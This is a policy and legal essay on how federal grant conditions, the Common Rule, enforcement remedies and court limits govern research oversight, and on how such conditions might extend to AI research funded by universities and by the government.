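In 1991, more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, a regulation to protect participants in research that those agencies conduct or fund. It relies mainly on institutional review boards, committees that must each include at least one nonscientist and one person from outside the institution. The board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and checks how researchers will obtain consent. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and the institution's leaders cannot overrule a refusal. Low-risk studies face a lighter process or none. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations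 and Policies* (2025) cites the three tiers of exempt, expedited and full review as a model for other research rules.

An institution that wants federal money for human research must first file an assurance, a written promise to the government that it will follow the Common Rule in federally funded studies. For many years the standard form also had an optional box that an institution could tick to extend this promise to all its human research, whoever paid for it.

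Recipients could decline this grant condition and still keep the grant. Ticking the box brought no extra money, and it let the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees assurances, investigate privately funded studies and hold the institution to the federal rules for them. Many universities ticked it anyway, since a single standard is easier to explain to researchers and looks better to the public.

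A growing number later withdrew, which administrators called "unchecking the box". Most kept reviewing privately funded studies under their own policies, which they could relax for surveys, interviews and other low-risk work without breaking a promise to the government. The University of Michigan, for instance, gave some low-risk studies without federal funding longer approval periods. The National Academies report counts universities' habit of going beyond federal requirements among the sources of needless administrative work, and suggests that they avoid taking on additional obligations.

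The difference from the NIH Guidelines is probably due largely to subject matter. Recombinant DNA rules apply to a limited set of laboratories, and a leak from one of them could harm everyone in the building. Human subjects research ranges from drug trials to questionnaires about shopping habits, and a badly designed questionnaire doesn't endanger participants in other studies. Covering all human subjects research is therefore a greater burden on the institution and harder to justify on safety grounds.

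### Attempts to make the extension compulsory

Federal officials tried more than once to make institutions review research that the government did not fund. The 1974 law that required review boards at institutions seeking federal health research grants could be read as covering all human research at those institutions. In 1979 HHS's predecessor proposed rules with that scope, but the final rules of 1981 required review only for research that the department conducted or funded.

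The government returned to the idea in July 2011, in an early notice of possible changes to the Common Rule. The change would have required any US institution that received funding for human research from a Common Rule agency to apply the rule to all its human research. This followed the approach of the NIH Guidelines and would have made the commitment in the optional box mandatory.

In September 2015 the agencies published a formal proposal, which they had narrowed to clinical trials. An institution with federal funding for human research would have had to apply the Common Rule to its privately funded trials, except those the Food and Drug Administration already regulated. The proposal focused on the studies most likely to injure someone, but a private clinic without federal money would still not have been covered.

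Universities and other commenters objected that the term "clinical trial" was broader than it seemed. It could include a study that assigned people to different exercise reminders and measured how much they walked, and reviewing such a study under the full federal rules would add work but little protection. Some commenters also questioned whether the agencies had the legal authority to regulate research they did not fund.

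The final rule of January 2017, issued after almost six years of work on wider coverage, left the proposal out. The agencies also announced that they would remove the optional box in the assurance that institutions had used to extend the Common Rule to all their research. Institutions could still do this as internal policy, but OHRP would no longer oversee the research they covered voluntarily. The agencies expected the change to encourage more flexible approaches to low-risk studies.

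### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for a week, without their knowledge, to see whether emotions spread through social networks. Its software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the reverse happened in the other group. The effect was about one emotional word in every thousand.

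Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. The paper relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Reporters soon found that the company had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment.

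Facebook had no federal funding for the work, so it had no assurance to honor. A Cornell press release initially named the Army Research Office as a funder, which might have changed the analysis, but the university corrected it to say that the study had received no external funding. The journal's policy required compliance with the Common Rule. Its editor published a statement of concern about consent, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule when it collected the data.

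Cornell's review board decided that the project did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results, not data on identifiable users. So no board under the Common Rule examined the study of nearly 700,000 people before it began, even though a university used to federal oversight took part.

The 2011 proposal would not have changed this. It would have required Cornell to apply the rule to all its human research, but the board based its decision on who had run the experiment, not on funding. The rule would still not have covered Facebook. Any university and company that work together can divide the work the same way, whether to avoid review or, as seems more likely here, because the company already has the data.

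A review board might well have approved the Facebook study. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer argued that a board could reasonably have found the risk minimal and waived the usual consent requirement. But it could also have asked how the researchers would protect users with depression, or required Facebook to tell people about the study afterward.

### Maryland's rule for every researcher

Since October 2002, Maryland law has forbidden any person to conduct research on a human subject except in accordance with the federal regulations. It sets aside the provisions that limit those regulations to certain kinds of research, so it applies to a study whoever pays for it. The legislature acted the year after a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, although that study had federal funding and the Common Rule already covered it.

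Like Cambridge in 1977, Maryland required researchers to follow a federal standard regardless of who funded their work, so it did not have to write its own rules. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop research that breaks the law, and anyone can request the minutes of a review board's meetings.

In 2014 two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook had violated this statute. The experiment included almost 700,000 users, so some were almost certainly in Maryland. The federal regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and it is hard to argue that a controlled experiment published in a leading scientific journal falls outside that definition. The professors wrote to the company and then asked the attorney general to act.

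Facebook denied that the law applied. The argument that would most help a company in its position is that the Common Rule was written for federally supported research and that Maryland adopted it with that limit. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which would then add almost nothing to federal law. A stronger defense is that the company was testing its product, as websites constantly do when they compare two versions of a page. Publication weakens that defense here, but the defense would protect a company that ran the same experiment and kept the results to itself, so a law meant to protect participants would give companies a reason to stop publishing.

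A court might also have refused to let Maryland regulate the whole experiment, since Facebook's staff designed and ran it from California on users in many places. No court decided any of these points, and the attorney general appears to have taken no public action. Maryland's experience is therefore weak evidence of whether such a statute would survive a serious challenge from a large company. It shows only that writing the duty into law does not ensure that an official will enforce it.

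Facebook announced an internal review process for sensitive research in October 2014. Like the biotechnology companies that registered with NIH, it volunteered for review, but unlike them it also chose the reviewers.

### Dependence on federal money

In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on NIH's recombinant DNA committee, writes that the Guidelines worked in the 1970s without a statute because most funding for the research was federal and scientists knew they could lose it if they ignored the rules. An institution that depends on federal funding will accept conditions on its private projects because it would lose far more by refusing than by complying.

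Federal spending on health-related research and development roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. The figures cover much more than recombinant DNA research, but they suggest how a grant condition can come to cover less of a field without being repealed. Universities were still bound by the condition, but a larger share of the research was happening elsewhere.

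A funder can respond by placing more conditions on the institutions it still supports, but a company with one small grant may then give up the grant, or could keep it in one legal entity and do its private work in another. The Guidelines apply to research "conducted at or sponsored by" the recipient, so whether they would cover work moved to a separate company depends on how large a role the recipient keeps in it.

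## Enforcing grant conditions, and the legal limits on them

If a recipient does not comply with grant conditions, the funding agency can impose remedies ranging from extra paperwork to a ban on all federal awards. The Constitution and the grant statutes limit which conditions the government can set and how it can cut off a grant. Researchers have tested those limits repeatedly since early 2025, when agencies began terminating large numbers of grants.

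### From extra conditions to debarment

eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, the online text of a rule that applies to most federal grants, lists the main remedies. An agency can first impose specific conditions, such as requiring the recipient to report more often or to spend its own money and claim it back. If the agency decides that such conditions cannot fix the problem, it can withhold payments until the recipient corrects it, or refuse to cover the costs of work that broke the rules. It can also suspend or terminate the award, deny the project further money, and start proceedings to exclude the recipient from other awards.

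Debarment is an exclusion from federal grants and contracts for a set period, usually up to three years. It applies across the executive branch, so a recipient debarred by one department cannot get grants or contracts from another. The government can suspend a recipient immediately while it prepares the case, but must give notice and a chance to respond before it debars anyone. Under the rules, agencies may use debarment to protect the government from unreliable partners, but not as punishment.

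Under the July 2026 policy on pathogen research, an investigator who fails to recognize and report that an experiment has unexpectedly become DGOF research could lose eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy sets out no hearing procedure of its own, but it requires penalties to be consistent with existing law, so agencies would presumably have to follow the debarment rules or offer similar protections.

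### Johns Hopkins and EcoHealth Alliance

On July 19, 2001, OHRP, the federal office that oversees research on people, suspended Johns Hopkins University's assurance. Ellen Roche had died on June 2 after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. OHRP found that the researchers and the review board had missed published reports of lung damage from the drug. It also found that the board approved most proposals without discussing them individually at a meeting.

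The suspension halted about 2,400 studies, except where stopping would have harmed a participant. Most of the studies had nothing to do with asthma. Hopkins, which received about $300 million a year from NIH, more than any other university, protested that the suspension was unwarranted. Within days it also produced a plan to correct the problems, and OHRP let research resume in stages less than a week after stopping it. OHRP, a small federal office, was able to force Hopkins to rebuild its review system without going to court because the university needed its research to resume quickly.

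The government took much longer to deal with EcoHealth Alliance, the nonprofit that passed about $600,000 of NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020, then reinstated and simultaneously suspended it in July. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general concluded that NIH had terminated the grant improperly. The same audit, which covered about $8 million in awards, found that EcoHealth had filed a progress report almost two years late and charged $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow. NIH restarted the grant that year without the Wuhan laboratory.

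On May 14, 2024, HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal awards and proposed to debar it. This cut off three NIH grants reportedly worth about $2.6 million a year. The department alleged, among other things, that EcoHealth had submitted its report late, had not promptly told NIH that an altered virus had grown faster than the grant terms allowed, and had not handed over the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. EcoHealth disputed the allegations. On January 17, 2025, HHS debarred the organization and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years.

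By then about six years had passed since the disputed experiments. Debarment could keep EcoHealth from receiving more federal money, but it came too late to affect how anyone reviewed that work.

### Why recipients must agree that compliance is "material"

The False Claims Act imposes a penalty for each false claim on top of triple damages. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) gives the range as $14,308 to $28,619 per claim, and ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) gave the same figures in mid-2026. The Act applies only to those who act "knowingly", which includes acting in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. An honest misjudgment about a borderline experiment would not qualify, although the investigator might still lose future funding under the 2026 policy.

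The broken rule must also be material, which roughly means that it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding standard and held that the government cannot make a rule material just by labeling it a condition of payment, although the label counts as evidence. If an agency keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material.

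This explains why the U.S. Government makes recipients of life-science awards agree that compliance is material. A university that has agreed to this will find it hard to argue later that its attestation about dangerous research was a formality. But a court could still decide that false attestations were not material if agencies routinely overlooked them. Agencies have until January 16, 2027, to add the term to their awards.

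Suppose the virologist at the university wins a $2 million NIH grant by attesting that the influenza experiment carries none of the listed risks, knowing that this is untrue. The university draws the money in 20 payments, and each request counts as a claim. If a court treats the whole grant as the government's loss, the calculation is:

- triple damages: 3 × $2,000,000 = $6,000,000;
- minimum penalties: 20 × $14,308 = $286,160;
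- maximum penalties: 20 × $28,619 = $572,380.

The total is between $6,286,160 and $6,572,380, less anything already repaid. The university might owe this even if its administrators knew nothing, because courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. It could argue that the government lost less than this because most of the research was useful, but that argument failed in 2012, when a federal appeals court allowed recovery of the full value of an NIH training grant at Cornell's medical school because the government had not received the program it agreed to fund.

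Penalties matter more when there are many small claims. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a pharmacy kickback case in which penalties made up almost half of a judgment of about $31 million against a salesman.

The Act also gives insiders a reason to report violations. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal research grants, and the former laboratory analyst who brought the case received $33.75 million. A review system that relies on scientists to declare their own risky work needs such witnesses because agency staff rarely see inside the laboratory. But the Supreme Court held in 2000 that private whistleblowers cannot use the Act to sue a state, which protects many public universities.

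The Justice Department has recently used the Act to enforce the administration's policies as well as to fight ordinary billing fraud. In April 2026, Gibson Dunn reports, a technology company paid about $17.1 million over allegations that its employment practices broke the anti-discrimination terms of its federal contracts. No comparable case appears to exist yet over a failure to submit pathogen research for review.

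None of these remedies can stop a researcher who gives up the money. If the virologist left the university and took the protocol to a company with no federal funding, the government could still sue over the earlier false statements, but it could not use the old grant to forbid the next experiment. Forbidding it would require a law that binds researchers directly, as Maryland's statute on human research does.

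### Which conditions Congress can set

The Supreme Court requires Congress to state grant conditions clearly. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities sued under a federal funding law that contained a "bill of rights" for patients like them. The Court held that this language did not bind the state because Congress had not made it an unambiguous condition of the funding, and a state cannot knowingly accept terms it cannot identify.

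A university penalized under the 2026 policy could make a similar argument about the policy's "non-trivial" likelihood test. The argument would be strongest for work that few scientists would have expected the policy to cover. It would be weaker if the agency had issued detailed guidance before the university accepted the grant. Courts do not expect a condition to spell out every case it might apply to, so a researcher who ignored an obvious risk would get little help from *Pennhurst*.

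*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the drinking-age case, added that a condition must relate to the federal interest in the program. The Court accepted that a higher drinking age would make highways safer, and that South Dakota remained free to refuse because it would lose only 5 percent of its highway money. A duty to review dangerous experiments clearly relates to life-science grants. Taking away a university's physics grants over a virology violation would be harder to justify under this test, which may be one reason the 2026 policy limits ineligibility to life-science funding.

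In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found for the first time that Congress had used a funding condition to coerce the states. The Affordable Care Act threatened states that did not expand Medicaid with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head." A private university could not easily use this precedent, even if federal grants paid for half its research, because the Court was protecting the independence of state governments. A state university has a better claim to that protection, but its life-science grants are usually a small part of the state's budget.

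The limits on controlling speech protect private recipients too. A 2003 law required organizations receiving federal HIV/AIDS funds to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some feared this would alienate the people they were trying to help. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement as applied to US groups. The government can choose what message to pay for, but it cannot use a grant to dictate what the recipient says outside the funded program.

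This complicates any attempt to extend a grant condition to research that others pay for, as the NIH Guidelines do. The Guidelines look fairly safe because rules on containing a virus mainly regulate conduct. A condition that stopped a scientist from publishing foundation-funded results would be much harder to defend.

The government's control over publication has limits even within a project it funds. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford University after NIH insisted on a contract term that would have let it block the release of preliminary findings from artificial heart research. The 2026 policy may lead to similar disputes, because its risk mitigation plans can include controls on what researchers disclose. The government would have a stronger reason to keep instructions for a dangerous virus secret than it had for early results on heart pumps, but a judge would still consider how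 much the controls covered and who applied them.

### When the president adds the condition

Congress had enacted the conditions in all of those cases, but courts have also rejected conditions that the executive branch added on its own. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, ruled that President Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized that condition.

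NIH ran into a similar problem in February 2025, when it announced that it would pay all institutions a flat 15 percent for overhead costs such as buildings and administration. Institutions had negotiated their own rates, often much higher, and Congress had barred NIH in its spending laws from changing that system. In January 2026 the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, held the cap unlawful. Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026) interprets the ruling as a sign that courts will keep holding agencies to their own regulations and to Congress's instructions on spending.

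Agencies also have less freedom to change a grant after awarding it. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration could not use a policy change to rewrite the terms of existing grants and then cancel them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. Agencies often avoid this problem by adding new terms when they release the next year's funding.

The 2026 policy has some support from Congress, since it cites a 2022 law on federal oversight of pathogen research. Agencies also have general authority to manage their grants. Courts do not seem to have decided whether this is enough to justify a five-year exclusion.

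### Philip Hamburger's objection

Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that some grant-based review is unconstitutional even if Congress approves it. In "The New Censorship" (2004) and the book *Purchasing Submission* (2021), he objects to the institutional review boards that examine research on people, much of which consists of asking questions, reading records and publishing the results. In seventeenth-century England, authors needed an official license to print, and Hamburger believes the First Amendment prohibits this kind of control above all others. On this view, a sociologist who must get a board's approval before interviewing anyone is in the same position as those authors.

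Hamburger argues that the federal government is responsible when a board refuses permission, even though universities run the boards, because the government requires them and tells them what to look for. He also argues that researchers' agreement to the system does not solve the constitutional problem. The Constitution limits the government for everybody's benefit, so a university cannot grant the government a power the Constitution withholds, even in exchange for funding.

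James Weinstein, a law professor at Arizona State University, replied in 2007 that most applications of the rules are constitutional. Giving someone an experimental drug is conduct, and the government can regulate it even if the researcher plans to write about it. Others point to *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on abortion counseling within a federally funded family planning program. Under that precedent, declining to pay for an activity is different from forbidding it, and a sociologist who objects to board review can look for another funder.

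Hamburger's argument is most persuasive for interviews and archival research, particularly where a university reviews every project regardless of funding. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule has since reduced the scope for that complaint by excluding oral history and journalism and making it easier for many surveys to avoid full review. No appeals court appears to have accepted the broader theory.

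The objection is even weaker for pathogen research, because growing an altered virus is plainly conduct rather than speech. It is stronger against rules on what a virologist may publish, and against review of software, which some courts have treated as speech.

### The grants terminated in 2025

In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities sent form letters ending research grants at the University of California. Their reasons included that a grant "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities," which closely follows the wording of a general rule on termination. In the letters, the agencies did not accuse anyone of breaking a condition. An agency that ends a grant because it no longer serves program goals or agency priorities does not have to try milder remedies first.

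NIH ended hundreds of grants in the same period. On June 16, 2025, a federal judge in Boston ruled these terminations "void and illegal" (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). The administration asked the Supreme Court to let it proceed with cuts worth $783 million. On August 21, the Court left the ruling against NIH's internal guidance in force but did not require NIH to restore the grants while the case continued. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, four justices would have granted the government's whole request and four would have denied it, so Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote decided the outcome.

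The reason is the Tucker Act, which covers contract claims against the government. A lawsuit that really seeks money the government owes under a grant belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court in Washington. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant. Federal district courts can order reinstatement, but only for claims that do not depend on the grant agreement.

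In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), six University of California researchers had sued on behalf of their colleagues, and a district judge ordered three agencies to restore the grants on June 23, 2025. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the researchers who complained only that the form letters gave no proper explanation, because the district court probably had no authority to hear what was really a contract claim.

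Those who had lost grants over diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice won because they had a constitutional claim. The government argued that it was merely declining to fund programs it considered contrary to the public interest. The court accepted that the government can close a program or define its purpose. But the agencies probably violated the First Amendment when they left the programs open and cancelled individual grants because of the views the grants seemed to express, in some cases after keyword searches.

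The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on November 16, 2026, which left $150 million in grants protected, according to Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026). Declining to hear a case does not mean the justices agree with the decision, and other appeals courts can still rule differently.

| What the researcher or university challenges | Court | Likely remedy |
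|---|---|---|
| An agency-wide policy on grants | Federal district court | An order setting the policy aside |
| The termination of a particular grant as unexplained or contrary to its terms | Court of Federal Claims | Money, but generally not reinstatement |
| The termination of a grant because of the viewpoint it expresses | Federal district court, according to the Ninth Circuit | Reinstatement |

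The boundaries between these categories are still changing. Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026) explains that the First Circuit allowed a challenge to NIH's overhead cap as a general policy, even though the cap affected payments under individual grants. Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reports that judges on the same court also seemed to think Harvard University had properly challenged a freeze of more than $2 billion in district court.

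Individual scientists have a further problem, because the university is normally the party to the grant. In a separate opinion in *Thakur*, Judge Morgan Christen acknowledged that the Court of Federal Claims might refuse to hear the researchers' claims for that reason, but concluded that this did not entitle them to sue in a district court. If a university chooses not to challenge a grant's termination, the scientist may therefore have no court in which to bring an ordinary complaint about it.

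Even the successful cases moved more slowly than the cuts. The California researchers waited about two months for the first order and 19 months for the Supreme Court to turn down the appeal. The district judge found that the terminations threatened to cause layoffs, interrupt graduate programs and end some projects entirely. The government suspended $584 million in grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the summer of 2025. A judge had restored most of the money by September, but the Daily Bruin described the university's research as still recovering a year later.

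A virologist with a paused influenza project would have a weaker case than the researchers who won in *Thakur*. The 2026 policy excludes a type of experiment regardless of the scientist's views, so a claim of viewpoint discrimination would probably fail. The virologist could ask a district court to set aside the policy as unlawful, or the university could seek unpaid money in the Court of Federal Claims. Neither route would necessarily restore the experiment's funding.

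## What grant conditions reach in AI research

The leading AI developers fund their research with money from investors and sales, so a condition on federal AI grants would mainly bind researchers at universities. University researchers spend far less than the companies, but they publish much of what they find, and other people could use some of it to cause harm.

### Public and private money

Companies account for more than 90 percent of notable new AI models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The count includes models that were never close to the frontier, so companies' share of the most capable models is probably higher.

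The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing power to develop its models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

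The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, received $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to Granted AI's *NSF's Quiet Revolution*. That money must cover every field NSF supports, from astronomy to science education. The table also includes what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects the largest cloud computing companies will invest this year, much of it in data centers.

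| | Amount | Compared with NSF's 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, all fields, fiscal year 2026 | $8.75 billion | 1 |
| Anthropic, computing to develop models, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.5 times |
| Anthropic, all computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | 1.1 times |
| The same, if that rate lasted a year | Nearly $40 billion | About 4.5 times |
| Largest cloud companies, capital spending, 2026 | $770 billion | 88 times |

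Anthropic's quarterly figure includes the cost of running models for customers, which is not research. According to Epoch AI, about 60 percent of the company's computing bill in 2025 went to developing models. If that share has held, Anthropic now spends about $24 billion a year on computing for research, nearly three times NSF's entire budget. The Defense and Energy departments and NIH also fund AI research, but only a small part of NSF's money goes to AI, so its full budget probably exceeds all federal AI grants combined.

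A small grant can carry a broad condition, as the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA show. NSF could in theory require any company that accepts a grant to submit all its model development for review, but a developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter would have no reason to agree to that for a few million.

University groups would find it much harder to refuse grant conditions. They devise training methods, test models for weaknesses, adapt models that companies have released and build AI tools for other sciences. A condition covering the whole institution would also reach their projects funded by foundations and corporate sponsors. It would not reach a professor's work during a year's leave at an AI company, or experiments that a corporate partner runs on its own machines, as Facebook did in its study of users' emotions.

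### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The boards that review research on people do not normally examine AI's effects on society. Under federal rules, they should disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and many decline to review AI projects without human participants. In 2020 Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues at Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review to consider those wider effects. Their paper *ESR* (2021) describes how they arranged a private version of a federal grant condition, in which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) withheld its AI research grants until applicants had completed the review.

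Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how their research design will reduce those risks. HAI judges the proposals on merit first, then passes the ones it wants to fund to a panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panelists read each proposal and score their level of concern from one to five. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, then decides which applicants must respond to its comments. Those applicants discuss changes with the panel's chairs until the panel is ready to make a recommendation, but HAI makes the final decision.

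The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project.

One team wanted to build sensors to detect stress at work. The team recognized that oppressive employers or governments might use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and a further exchange, the team agreed to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from buying a product with weaker privacy protections.

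Researchers on 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although more than a third of those whose proposals had not been sent back would do so only if required. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. In interviews, four researchers named a specific change they had made, and one of them was considering rebuilding a whole project around privacy. An engineer described spending two hours thinking up bad uses of the team's technology, to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel. Others wanted more help, including a medical researcher who complained that the panel raised problems without helping to judge how serious they were or whether the benefits outweighed them.

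These results are encouraging but limited. The journal version of the study, *Ethics and society review* (2021), gives a range of 37 to 77 percent around the 58 percent figure. Nobody measured the researchers' habits beforehand, and a few had applied to the program because it included an ethics review. The panel's written comments are better evidence. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

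By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about 15 hours. The most common risks were bias (80 percent of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61 percent) and worsening inequality (60 percent). Stanford's list of seven common risks did not include loss of human control over an AI system, a major concern about frontier AI.

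The review has dealt with at least one clearly dangerous capability. A team was planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and an example in the application form showed them that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel considered the team's first safeguards too weak. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for more advice. The Stanford group then began developing a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

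Stanford HAI can insist on these conditions because applicants badly want its money. It reported that 272 teams competed for 29 seed grants in 2025. That year's call for proposals, *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*, still listed the review's recommendation among the selection criteria.

The European Union ran a similar system on a much larger scale under Horizon 2020, its main research program from 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the ethics procedure that every proposal in line for funding went through. Applicants completed a checklist, and two or more outside experts screened the proposals that seemed to need it. The volume of applications is therefore not a decisive reason to reject a government version.

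### What Congress told NSF to do

NSF already has a statutory basis for a modest version of this review. A 2022 provision, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, gave the agency two years to start requiring applicants to address ethical and societal considerations where they apply. Applicants can describe foreseeable risks and a plan to reduce them, or state that none are apparent. NSF's director must evaluate the answers but decides how much weight to give them. The duty is weak, but it comes from Congress, so NSF would be on firmer legal ground than agencies that have added conditions solely on a president's instructions.

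The deadline passed in August 2024, but NSF was still collecting advice that autumn. Its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* closed to comments on December 13. The Stanford group suggested adding one or two reviewers with the right expertise to NSF's existing panels. FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, wanted a separate process because NSF picks panelists for their scientific knowledge, and they may know little about ethics or security. COGR, an association of research universities, urged NSF to build on reviews that institutions already conduct.

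It is unclear whether NSF ever changed its instructions. In December 2025 the National Science Board (2025), which oversees the agency, called NSF's two existing criteria for judging proposals sufficient. These are intellectual merit and "broader impacts", the part of the application where the Stanford group would put questions about harm. The board's survey suggests that this part needs work first, since 96 percent of NSF staff found it clear how to assess intellectual merit but only 53 percent said the same of broader impacts.

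### A proposal for committees with a veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving universities the power to block harmful uses of AI research, especially military ones. NSF would require each institution it funds to set up a Dual-Use Research Governance Committee with at least two faculty members, one ethicist or policy expert, and two representatives of communities that the research might affect. The committee would review any NSF-funded work on autonomous systems before the researchers published it, licensed it or entered a commercial partnership, and the institution would publish the committee's decisions. An institution that broke the rules could lose future funding.

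Review under the sample grant condition would be stricter than Stanford's because the committee could refuse permission. But the condition covers only research "supported by this grant", so a private sponsor could fund the same project without any review. So could the Defense Department, unless it adopted the condition too, which is a serious gap in a plan aimed at military uses. The trigger is also narrow, since a language model that gave expert help with making a pathogen might not count as an autonomous system.

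Review just before publication would also come too late to prevent harm during a model's training or the laboratory's private use of it. It would invite the constitutional objections that Stanford raised successfully against NIH in 1991. Sahoo and colleagues say elsewhere that a veto should apply to the transfer and use of research but not to its publication, yet their sample term does not follow that limit.

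They acknowledge that universities might set up committees too weak to stop anything. Their mathematical model cannot show how likely this is, because it assumes every veto is enforced.

### AI models that design pathogens

Suppose a university group wants a federal grant to train an AI model that designs more transmissible influenza viruses. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" (roughly, a listed foreign country, institution or person). If the group also proposes to make one of the viruses, the policy applies in full.

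This makes some sense, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and most such models have harmless uses. But if the research group publishes the model, a laboratory with no federal money can make the virus without review. The policy leaves this problem to an interagency group that will monitor developments in AI and biology.

NSF may change its own rules in the same way. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that a draft revision from the summer of 2026 replaces the term "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function". If NSF adopts the new term with the July policy's definition, its main rule on dangerous research will contain little about AI.

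### Federal computers, land and loans

The government also supports AI by means other than grants, such as time on federal supercomputers. A review condition would be easy to attach to that time, because the operator approves projects individually and can cut off a user at once. In January 2023, the federal task force planning the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to computing power and data, recommended a similar measure, screening proposed projects for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The pilot opened a year later but appears not to have made an independent safety review a condition of access. Such a condition would bind mostly academics and small firms, since the leading developers have their own computing power or rent it from cloud companies.

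A plan to lease federal land has come closest to imposing a duty of safety review on frontier AI developers. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for large AI data centers. The order called for developers using the sites to cooperate with government testing of their models for national security risks. President Trump revoked the order that July, apparently before any developer had signed a lease on those terms, and the replacement order offered land and financial support without a similar duty.

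A lease of federal land could give the government more lasting influence than a grant, because a company cannot easily move a finished data center. Before signing, the company can look for private land instead, so the government's bargaining power would depend on how much faster the company could get electricity and permits at a federal site.

Loans are a less direct route to oversight than grants. LawAI ranks funding conditions among the more promising existing tools for overseeing frontier AI, and suggests attaching them to support under the Defense Production Act. Title III of that law lets the president offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to industries essential to national defense. The sums have been small by AI standards, such as $133 million for mask production in April 2020, and the law's main powers were due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed them.

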